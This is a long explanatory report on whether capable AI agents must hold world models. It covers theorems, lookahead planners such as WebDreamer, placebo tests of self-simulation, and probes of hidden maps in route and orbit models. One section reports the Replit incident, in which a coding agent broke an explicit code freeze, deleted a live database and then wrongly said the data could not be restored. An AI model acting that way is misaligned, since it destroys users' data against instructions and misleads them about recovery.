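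The test didn't include model-free agents, so it doesn't support the theorem's most surprising claim, that they have world models too. Each agent tested learned an explicit world model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the test shows that a questioner can recover a model from choices alone when the agent has one. For model-free agents, the evidence comes from the proof and from studies of networks' internal activity.

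### Average failure and random choices

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on an agent's worst failure with a limit on its average failure over the either-or goals, which is closer to how developers measure real agents. Using an average limit partly explains why the DeepMind procedure worked on agents that failed completely at some goals. The paper also allows agents that choose partly at random.

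In one version of Nayebi's bound, the average error over all transitions is at most about

1.7/√*m* + 1.5 × (average failure rate)

plus a small term that shrinks as 1/*m*, where *m* is again the number of moves. The constants can be adjusted, but however long the goals are, the second part never falls below the average failure rate. At best, an agent that fails 2% of the time on average could have probabilities that are off by two percentage points on average. That is too coarse for the clinic, and the errors could be concentrated on exactly the rare harms that matter most.

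*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the limit on worst failure and also allows random choices. The failure rate must then be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between L and R. Its 50% chance of success would always be at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would provide no information. The bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for a perfect agent with 25 moves and *P* = 0.5.

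Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original goals allow a given number of misses in any order, so the number of alternatives grows very quickly. The agent only needs to choose between two fixed sequences, such as one missed treatment and a series of treatments without a miss. With a 1% risk of a miss, a perfect agent prefers the series until it is 459 moves long, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. A questioner can work out the risk from the length at which the agent switches.

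### Agents that see only part of the state

The original proof applies only to an agent that sees everything, which Richens and colleagues listed as a limitation. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The either-or goals have no time limit, so an agent that can't tell which state it is in only has to choose the right option at the start. It can then act at random until it happens to take the right action in the right state.

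This extension depends on stating goals in terms of what really happens. Cifuentes points out that when goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the true probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail if speed mattered. The clinic's assistant sees a calendar, which doesn't record whether a patient went to another hospital or became ill at home. If the clinic judges the assistant by the calendar, even perfect performance doesn't prove it has learned anything about the patients.

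Nayebi instead asks what the agent must remember. Suppose two patients have identical calendar entries, but one of them mentioned last month that their phone number was about to change. If the right bets for the two patients are clear and opposite, an assistant that treats their histories as the same will bet wrongly on one of them. An agent that rarely loses such bets must therefore keep the histories apart in its memory.

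Simple bets reveal only which side of 50% a risk is on, so they can't distinguish 1% from 20%. Nayebi instead compares the event with a lottery whose odds are known. The assistant chooses between winning if the patient misses the treatment and winning if a ticket with a 5% chance comes up. Repeating this with different odds shows how likely the assistant thinks a miss is. In this version, the assistant also isn't asked to cause any misses, since the actions are fixed in advance and it only places a bet.

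### New goals, new environments and causes

The 2025 theorem covers agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. A year earlier, Richens and Everitt studied agents that face changes in the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition that, to keep control of an outcome when other things change, the agent has to know what influences that outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

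According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose the clinic's records show that patients with outdated phone numbers also tend not to confirm their appointments. An assistant can predict both facts from last week's records without knowing whether one causes the other. But if the clinic corrects all the numbers, the assistant needs to know the direction of cause and effect to predict whether more patients will confirm. The 2024 result is more relevant for an assistant that will move between clinics or work through a change of booking system.

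Nayebi proves that even perfect transition probabilities, which are enough to predict what will happen if the agent takes an action, are in general not enough to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients miss a treatment when the assistant moves their appointment, and 5 in 1,000 when it doesn't. The five who would miss it without a move may be among the ten, or they may be entirely different people. The clinic could use these probabilities to decide whether to allow moves, but could not tell a particular patient whether the move caused them to miss their treatment.

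Yamin and colleagues also point out that both DeepMind proofs concern an agent that is given its task or a description of its environment. They study an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. If two clinics look identical on screen but require different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. The transition probabilities can be recovered only if the memory is also good enough to estimate the value of actions for additional goals that test one-step predictions.

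### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove it for any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people still argue about whether the 1970 paper proves what its title claims.

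Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, not every good one, although the 1970 paper's title leaves out the word "simple". Richens and colleagues have a more basic objection. On their reading, the proof shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model, but the response can be the same in every state. For example, a clinic assistant that refuses every request to move an infusion would never cause a missed infusion by moving one, and its constant refusal would count as a model of the clinic.

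Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They show that whenever an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Their result covers far more cases than the original, including agents that regulate their own bodies. But the model is partly the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, which is how they explain simple robots that seem to manage without a model. The 2025 theorem proves more because its procedure returns estimates of real transition probabilities. The clinic could check those estimates against its records and find them wrong.

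### Information without planning

The theorem does not show how an agent uses what it has learned. Suppose an agent looked up its moves in an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and a questioner could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, yet it would never predict anything when it acted. Whoever filled in the table would have needed knowledge of the environment, but the table would store only the resulting actions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

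This qualifies the slogan on Richens and colleagues' conference poster, "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "Model-free" refers only to training, so the theorem doesn't rule out reaching AGI that way, but it shows that the resulting agent would have an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit models, as LeCun proposes, because developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning one. But the theorem is just as compatible with continuing to train policies and letting the model develop inside them. It rules out the stronger reading of Brooks, in which an agent becomes broadly capable without learning how the world responds to it.

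Another criticism is that choosing well between "at most three misses in ten" and "more than three" already amounts to predicting misses, so it is less surprising than it sounds that an agent good at such choices has learned the probability of a miss. The theorem's force therefore depends on whether an agent that is broadly capable in the ordinary sense would also be good at these unusual goals. A high score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't settle that, since finished freelance projects don't provide a value for *n* or *d*.

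More conventional goals reveal much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a single reward, and an observer who at first considers every possible environment equally likely. Learning the agent's optimal policy gives the observer log₂(number of actions) bits for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas an environment of that size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The paper's explainer on LessWrong adds that agents can achieve many goals without full information about the world, and that finding information in a policy is still far from showing that it has the structure of a world model. An assistant trained for one narrow job could therefore do it perfectly and still contain little of the information an inspector would want.

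In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, prove that agents which carry out a general range of language instructions must have a partial world model, covering the states and actions that matter for achieving what the user intends. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, agents with partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents with full ones. But a model limited to the user's intentions may be efficient precisely because it leaves out side effects, such as a missed infusion when an agent tidies a calendar. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test.

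An auditor could use the DeepMind procedure even if the company keeps the network's weights private. To measure a single risk, the auditor could halve the range of possible values of *k* with each question, so even a goal with 9,900 moves would need only 14 questions. It would be harder to find out how far to trust the answers. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, whose success depends on the probability the auditor wants to know. Richens and colleagues could calculate it because they had built the environment themselves. The auditor could have the assistant carry out the moves many times to see how often it succeeds, but could then measure the risk directly by counting the missed treatments. And an assistant trained to avoid harm would refuse any task that calls for more than *k* missed treatments, so its choices would reflect its rules and reveal little about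 its predictions.

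## Language-model agents that predict an action's result before taking it

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no changes for the time being (a code freeze). After nine days of work, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, by SaaStr's count. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand.

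Accounts differ on what the eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr says they were about the freeze. A report by The Register in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, quotes Lemkin giving the same number just after it describes a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 invented people. Either way, the agent had been clearly told to leave things alone.

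### What a prediction would have had to contain

To be useful, the agent's prediction had to include that the business relied on the tables its commands would empty. Predicting only that they would empty some tables would not have been enough, because programmers empty test tables all the time. Lemkin's app used one database for both testing and live data, which he had not realised. In the notation used earlier, an agent can be right about what action *a* does and still be wrong about the present state *s*.

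The agent had also just seen some database queries come back empty. If it took this to mean that the tables were empty, it could consistently have predicted that deleting them would lose nothing, though this is a guess. The agent said that it "panicked", but it gave that explanation only when Lemkin questioned it, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused it to run the commands.

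The agent also had to predict whether anyone could undo the deletion. It got this wrong because, according to SaaStr, it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Believing that the loss would be permanent might have held the agent back before the deletion, but afterwards this mistaken belief nearly stopped Lemkin from trying to recover the data.

Even a perfect prediction would have helped only if the agent had treated the loss as bad, and an agent that obeyed the freeze would not have needed a prediction. Replit's main fix doesn't depend on prediction either. The company now gives each app separate databases for testing and live data, and keeps the agent out of the live one by default. Where a developer can do this, it is surely better than relying on the agent's foresight. But the clinic's assistant has to work on the live calendar, because its job is to move real appointments.

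### Propose, predict, score, act

Websites pose the same difficulty, since an agent cannot always take back an order or a message. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that predicts before it clicks. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the model describes in words how the page would change. It then rates the predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if it would be going wrong. WebDreamer averages several such ratings and carries out the best action:

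*a*ₜ = arg max score(sim(*o*ₜ, *a*))

Here *o*ₜ is the page the agent sees now, "sim" is the prediction, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest score. The agent then looks at the real page and starts again. In Gu and colleagues' example, an agent on a shopping site compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box, and "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8.

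This loop is the same as the one in LeCun's planner, but it uses sentences instead of encodings and a rating instead of a cost. The sentences are much easier to check because a person can read them. But the rating measures only progress on the task, so the scorer might well rate a deletion as on track if it made the next step possible.

Gu and colleagues tested the loop on three sets of web tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing the actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

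| Source of the predictions | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o itself | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B, the same small model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The rise from 26.0% to 37.0% became the best-known result. That is 11 more tasks out of 100, so some of the gain could be luck, but success rates also rose on the other two sets. These rates are long out of date.

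For comparison, the team ran VisualWebArena with tree search, in which the agent actually tries several paths and goes back when one fails. Tree search completed 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but on the shopping tasks it took 786 seconds on average, against 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for an agent with no lookahead. It also works only on a copy of a website that the researchers can reset.

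When WebDreamer predicted two or three steps ahead instead of one, it still beat the agent without lookahead, but by a smaller margin. The model tended to predict clicks on useful buttons that did not exist on its own predicted page, so every path began to look promising.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the predictions caused the gain by removing them and having the scorer rate the bare actions. Most of the improvement disappeared, and they concluded that simulation played a crucial role. But removing the predictions also removed all the text describing each action, which turned out to matter.

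### Self-simulation and trained text world models

In self-simulation, a single network such as GPT-4o proposes clicks, predicts their results and scores them, using whatever implicit world model it has. The alternative is a separate network trained to predict the results, such as Dreamer-7B, which this report calls an explicit world model.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a predictor that takes a state and a possible action and describes the next state in text. That text might be a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Developers can make a text world model by prompting an existing language model, training a model on records of actions and results, or having a model write a program that works out the next state.

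To train Dreamer-7B, Gu and colleagues had a program click and type its way around the web more or less at random. A larger model compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described the change. This produced 3.1 million examples. *Imagine-then-Plan*, a January 2026 paper, uses a different source. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains its predictor on expert demonstrations together with the agent's own attempts, and minimises the average of

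−log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

where *s*′ is the state that really followed. The quantity is large when the model gave the real result a low probability. Adding the agent's own attempts should matter a great deal, because experts seldom try things that fail, and a predictor trained only on experts would see few failures.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two models trained to predict the results of actions. Their training data included more than 10 million records of agents at work in seven settings, including command lines, web search, programming and Android phones. The team tested the models on 2,170 real steps, using another language model to compare each prediction with what happened. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, against 54.7 for the same model without this training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training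 as a predictor. By this measure, a general model can predict almost as well as a specialised one. All of them did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8.

The judge requires an exact match only where the result follows from what the predictor has been shown. For things that already existed, such as the contents of a file the agent has never opened, it accepts any plausible answer, so these scores are not percentages of correct predictions. This is fair to the predictor, which can't work out such facts from what it has been shown. But Lemkin's loss depended on a fact of this kind, which database the app was connected to, and a predictor could score well on this test and still miss it.

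An auditor can test a separate predictor on its own. In a self-simulating agent, the same network predicts an action's result and scores it, so the scorer is likely to have the same gaps as the predictor. If the network hasn't learned that a command is dangerous, neither its prediction nor its score will reflect the danger.

### A placebo test with 1,590 decisions

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Chen and Chen tested what self-simulation adds to a planner like WebDreamer's. They changed only the note that the scorer read beside each action. The note could be the model's own prediction, the true result, or a placebo, such as neutral text of the same length.

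Chen and Chen used ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes, where an agent has to find household objects and, for instance, heat a mug or look at a CD under a lamp. The game follows fixed rules, so a conventional planning program could work out the best action exactly. They took 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf on the other side of the room. Picking at random would be right about 26% of the time. They tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model gave the best action the highest score.

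| Note beside each action | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its own predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The true results, swapped between actions | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |

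True results raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the models' own predictions made almost no difference. Swapping in notes about the wrong action clearly misled the scorer, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it ignores the notes.

One of Llama's decisions shows how a prediction can do harm. The agent is at a bin that contains the CD it needs. Without notes, it correctly gives taking the CD the highest score. It then predicts the result of going to the bin, where it already is. The game would have responded "Nothing happens," but the agent predicts that it will arrive and find the CD. This raises the score for the pointless move from 6.82 to 7.47 out of 9, above the score for taking the CD.

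Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, describing what each was meant to do instead of what it would do. Qwen and Gemma made that mistake only about a quarter of the time, but their predictions didn't help them either, because they mostly predicted failure for actions they had already ranked last without any note.

If so, predictions should help when they come from a better-informed source. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's predictions instead of its own, while Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points. The true results helped most in the 572 decisions where the best action was to look somewhere new, adding 18 to 21 points. In those cases they revealed what was in the drawer, which a model cannot find out through self-simulation.

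### Why the same predictions helped over whole games

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 full games of up to 40 steps. This time the models proposed their own actions, and each choice affected what came next. These are the percentages of games each model completed.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, without scoring | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Score the actions, no notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
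| Notes on what each action is meant to achieve | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Notes that only recall earlier observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| The true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen completed 121 games instead of 109 when it used its own predictions, about as many as with the true results. But when it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time.

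The recall notes, which contain no predictions, account for most of this gain. Beside "go to shelf 4", such a note contains only what the agent saw on shelf 4 earlier, or the fact that it hasn't been there. With these notes, Qwen completed 117 games, so they produced eight of the twelve extra games. In the single decisions, the same kind of note had changed Qwen's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The difference lies in how much the agent has to keep track of. Half of the single decisions came from the first three steps of a game, when there was little to remember. Fifteen steps later, the observation that shelf 4 is empty is somewhere in a long record, and the words "go to shelf 4" don't remind the agent of it. Without notes, Qwen often searched the same row of shelves twice, and 39% of its moves were to places it had already visited. Its own predictions cut this to 32%, and the recall notes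 cut it to 29%. A prediction about going back to shelf 4 mostly repeats what the agent saw there, so it works as a reminder.

Qwen's guesses about new places may account for the other four games. They were right only one time in three, but a place visited without lookahead contained the object just 16% of the time. Four games out of 134 could also be luck. The true results probably did no better partly because the limit of 40 steps was generous. Qwen needed 12.7 steps on average with true results and 13.7 with its own predictions, so with predictions it looked in a few more wrong cupboards but still finished in time.

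Gemma's own predictions improved its results by 6.0 points over scoring without notes, but scoring had already made its results worse. With the whole procedure, it completed 76.9% of games, slightly fewer than when it simply acted. Llama was too weak for this part of the study.

The study covers one predictable text game and three open models of modest size, and ran the full games only once for each method. It did not repeat WebDreamer's web tasks. Reminders may explain part of WebDreamer's rise from 26.0% to 37.0%, since Gu and colleagues' comparison could not separate the effect of the prediction from that of the extra text. But web pages are less familiar than kitchens, so an actual prediction may help more there.

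The clinic could easily apply this by having the software show, beside the option of moving an infusion, that the last message to this patient's number failed. The assistant may have read that weeks ago, and the reminder would show it again when the assistant is choosing what to do, without requiring a prediction. The reminder would not help if the number had stopped working since the last message.

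### Agents with a perfect simulator they could choose to use

Chen and Chen's planner automatically placed a note beside every action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues studied what happens when the agent has to ask a world model for a prediction. They tested nine models that handle both images and text, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

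The agents' tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, find their way around a house, move objects with a simulated robot arm, and play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. At each turn, an agent could act or try the action in a world model first. For these tasks the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The team compared these agents with agents that didn't know about the world model, and also tested agents that had to simulate before acting.

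Five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 30% of tasks, including GPT-5 (21%), GPT-4o (18%) and the smallest Qwen model (7%). Three others used it in 53% to 66% of tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all. Access to the simulator did not generally help. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Maverick, which used the simulator most, had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. Forcing agents to simulate made results even worse.

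So the agents' reluctance to use the simulator was not the main problem. When they failed, they often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Some ignored the simulator's results, and others misread them. They also tended to test a single plan to confirm it instead of comparing several. GPT-4o sorted the failures by cause, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The agents that called the simulator most often in a task also did worst, but hard tasks may prompt more calls.

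The set-up may have hurt the agents' performance. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses one of the turns allowed for the task, so an agent that simulates every action first can run out. Simulated and real results also go into the same record, where an agent could confuse them. GPT-5 did benefit from simulation on the tasks where a wrong move cannot be undone. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

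A second test used questions about pictures, with a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used the generator, and hardly any scores changed. The generator sometimes produced flawed images, so this test is weaker evidence about the agents.

Qian and colleagues' agents could get correct predictions but mostly failed to benefit from them, whereas Chen and Chen's models benefited every time they received them. The tasks and models differ, but the most likely reason is how the predictions were delivered. Chen and Chen's software collected a predicted result for every option and presented the results side by side. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide what to ask, when to stop and what the answers meant. Newer models may be better at this, as GPT-5's results suggest.

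### Where trained predictors helped in 2026

Trained predictors can provide information that the agent lacks. Li and colleagues report that trained models predict the next state in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. Such a model should correctly identify impossible actions, which Llama got wrong, but it could not predict the contents of an unopened drawer in a new home.

The gains in finished tasks have been smaller than that figure might suggest. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) adds a predictor that keeps improving from experience. With up to five tries allowed, agents that used its forecasts did as well as or better than agents that planned without them across the settings tested. But only the first try counts when a retry can't undo the mistake, as with a deletion or a missed infusion. On the first try, with one of the models, agents using the predictor did better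 in both settings of a science game, the same in one ALFWorld setting, and worse in the other.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in WebDreamer, which has to pick one of its options even if all of them look bad. In the new system, a judge reviews the predictions and sends poor options back with reasons, and the agent proposes new ones. This raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points on VisualWebArena and 1.3 on Online-Mind2Web, or about four more tasks on each. After a set number of rounds, the agent still carries out the best option it has, so the predictor can delay a bad action but lacks the kind of veto Yoshua Bengio has proposed.

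The largest gains come from using predictors in training. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a smaller Qwen model practised on 4,000 office and computer tasks in which the trained predictor simulated the computer. Its score on one test of real tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general model simulated the computer instead, the score was 47.8, so the predictor's quality mattered.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also trained agents to search an invented internet of made-up products and people. Their score on a real search task rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while agents that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The team instructed the simulator to give incomplete answers in its search results, so the agents learned to open the pages and read them. The simulator had to behave like a search engine, but its facts didn't have to be true. This only worked when the team told the simulator how to respond. In another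 set of tasks, training without such instructions lowered the score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5.

The team also trained an agent to predict results itself, then tested it on ordinary tasks. It improved on all seven tests, and the predictions it made while working on a command line were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, the agent had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages. It correctly predicted that changing the delivery route would not help, because the server checks the recipient first, and fixed the right setting. Before the training, the model had assumed that the server checks the route first, and it ran out of time.

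The comparison doesn't show that better prediction caused the better results, because only one of the models had extra training, and extra training of another kind might have helped too. Chen and Chen cite two 2026 studies that replaced the correct answers in such training with mismatched or empty ones and still found much of the gain.

Another way to give a predictor missing knowledge is to let it look things up. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that three language models could pick the true next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time, but wrote a correct plan for a whole task in only 50% to 65% of cases. With a relevant tutorial to read, they wrote correct plans in 85% to 95% of cases. After the deletion, Replit similarly gave its agent access to the documentation on restoring data.

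### Whether the prediction has to be accurate

In the household games, an agent could gain from predicting even when its predictions were poor. Qwen did as well with its own mostly wrong predictions as with correct ones, and got much of the benefit from notes that contained no prediction. This weakens the argument that an agent needs a world model because it does better with lookahead, since it may have needed a reminder more. The same may be true of the agents that finish paid projects on the Remote Labor Index, many of which reason at length before they act.

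The theorem about capable agents leaves open whether a network uses the information it contains. In this example, a network can contain the information that shelf 4 is empty and still go back to shelf 4. Writing out a prediction is one way to get the network to use that information.

But in these games a bad choice used up only a step or two of the agent's 40. The Replit agent made one bad choice, and the data was gone until Lemkin found a way to restore it. For actions like that, the results for single decisions are the better guide, and in those results the models improved only with information they didn't already have. A reminder of the freeze might have saved Lemkin's data, but an agent that had never learned that the test and live databases were the same could not have discovered it by predicting the result of its action.

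A prediction can be useful without being accurate about everything. When Chen and Chen corrected only the models' predictions of whether each action would work, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points. They also cite a 2026 study of trained predictors in which plan quality was strongly related to error on the things that mattered for the decision, but only weakly related to total error. A prediction could have prevented the loss of Lemkin's data even if it was wrong about nearly everything except that the data was live.

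An auditor should therefore be wary of a company that offers a higher success rate as proof that its agent foresees consequences. Comparing the predictions with what happened, especially for commands that fail or destroy something, and running the agent again with recall notes in place of the predictions would be more informative. If the agent does equally well with the notes, its success rate was not a test of the predictions.

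## A taxi-route model with a wrong map, and how hidden world models are checked

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give driving directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. The team took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on the true street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "east" or "north-west". The networks, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, learned to predict the next direction.

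The networks did very well by ordinary standards. A car could have followed 96% to 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of start and destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Here the state is the car's position and the action is a turn. A network that had learned where every turn leads would therefore have an implicit world model of Manhattan, but further tests showed that none of them had one.

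### Two tests of a hidden map

Predicting a legal next turn is weak evidence that a network has kept track of the car's position. Vafa and colleagues explain why with a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

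The team therefore looked further ahead, using an idea from formal language theory. Two positions are different only if some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. This leads to two tests.

The compression test takes two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. The same onward routes are possible after both, so the network should treat them alike. Similarly, the clinic's assistant should treat an infusion it moved to Wednesday and then to Thursday like one it moved straight to Thursday. For each pair of routes, the team generated 30 onward routes after one and checked whether the network accepted them after the other. The network failed the pair if it gave any turn a probability below 1%.

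The distinction test compares routes that end in different places. "East, then north" might be possible from one corner but lead into a building from another. Recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts from the right place and rejects from the wrong one. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts from only one of the places that are in fact possible only from there.

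The team compared three sets of training routes: the shortest ones, the shortest ones under simulated traffic, and random wandering.

| Test | Shortest | Simulated traffic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression precision | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
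| Valid trips, 1% of turns changed | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of turns changed | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% of turns changed | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The compression scores are low partly because the test is strict, and they depend on the 1% threshold. But an easier version that checked only one turn ahead would have hidden the problem, because the random-route network scored 100% on it instead of 50%.

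### Detours and impossible streets

To create the detours in the last rows, the team sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest training routes average about 40 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 67% of trips (0.99⁴⁰) will have none. The shortest-route network completed 69% of its trips at that rate, so it probably failed nearly every trip with even one detour.

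Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the directions implied. Their program followed each route on the real map and, when the network gave an impossible turn, added the street that allowed as many of the remaining directions as possible to work. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above their neighbours. To rule out random mistakes as the cause, the team added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors and drew a map from those. That map looked much closer to the real one.

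The map in the main paper comes from the random-route network, which coped best with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't make a network fail at everything. The random routes included places that a driver on the shortest route never visits. That network also had far more data, but variety probably mattered more than quantity, because the simulated-traffic network had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and did no better. An assistant that learned only from a clinic's best receptionists might have the same weakness as the shortest-route network, since it would rarely have seen a schedule that had already gone wrong.

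### Planetary orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of their positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. But Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from their elliptical shape, decades before Newton explained them by a force:

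*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the team trained it further to output the strength of this force. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the network's answers gave

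*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. When the team applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times. The strange formulas describe the network's poor answers to a new question, and nobody found them inside the network. They do show that its skill at forecasting positions didn't carry over to forces. Ellipses are enough to forecast an undisturbed planet, but working out what a rocket engine would do to its path requires the force.

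The same team studied networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line. These networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the team trained one network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Similarly, an assistant trained only to find permitted slots could treat two patients alike because the same slots are open to both, even if only one is due an infusion.

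Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the 2025 team had presented the data. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network, which had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. In their simpler set-up, a network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited it to two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

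The network with the longer context also made better forecasts. It had a good model of orbits, but the model was Kepler's rather than Newton's, so an auditor who tested only for Newton's would have missed it.

### Tests of larger and newer models

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases.

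In 2025 the orbit team tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they may have known Newton's law but failed to apply it. Newer models may well do better.

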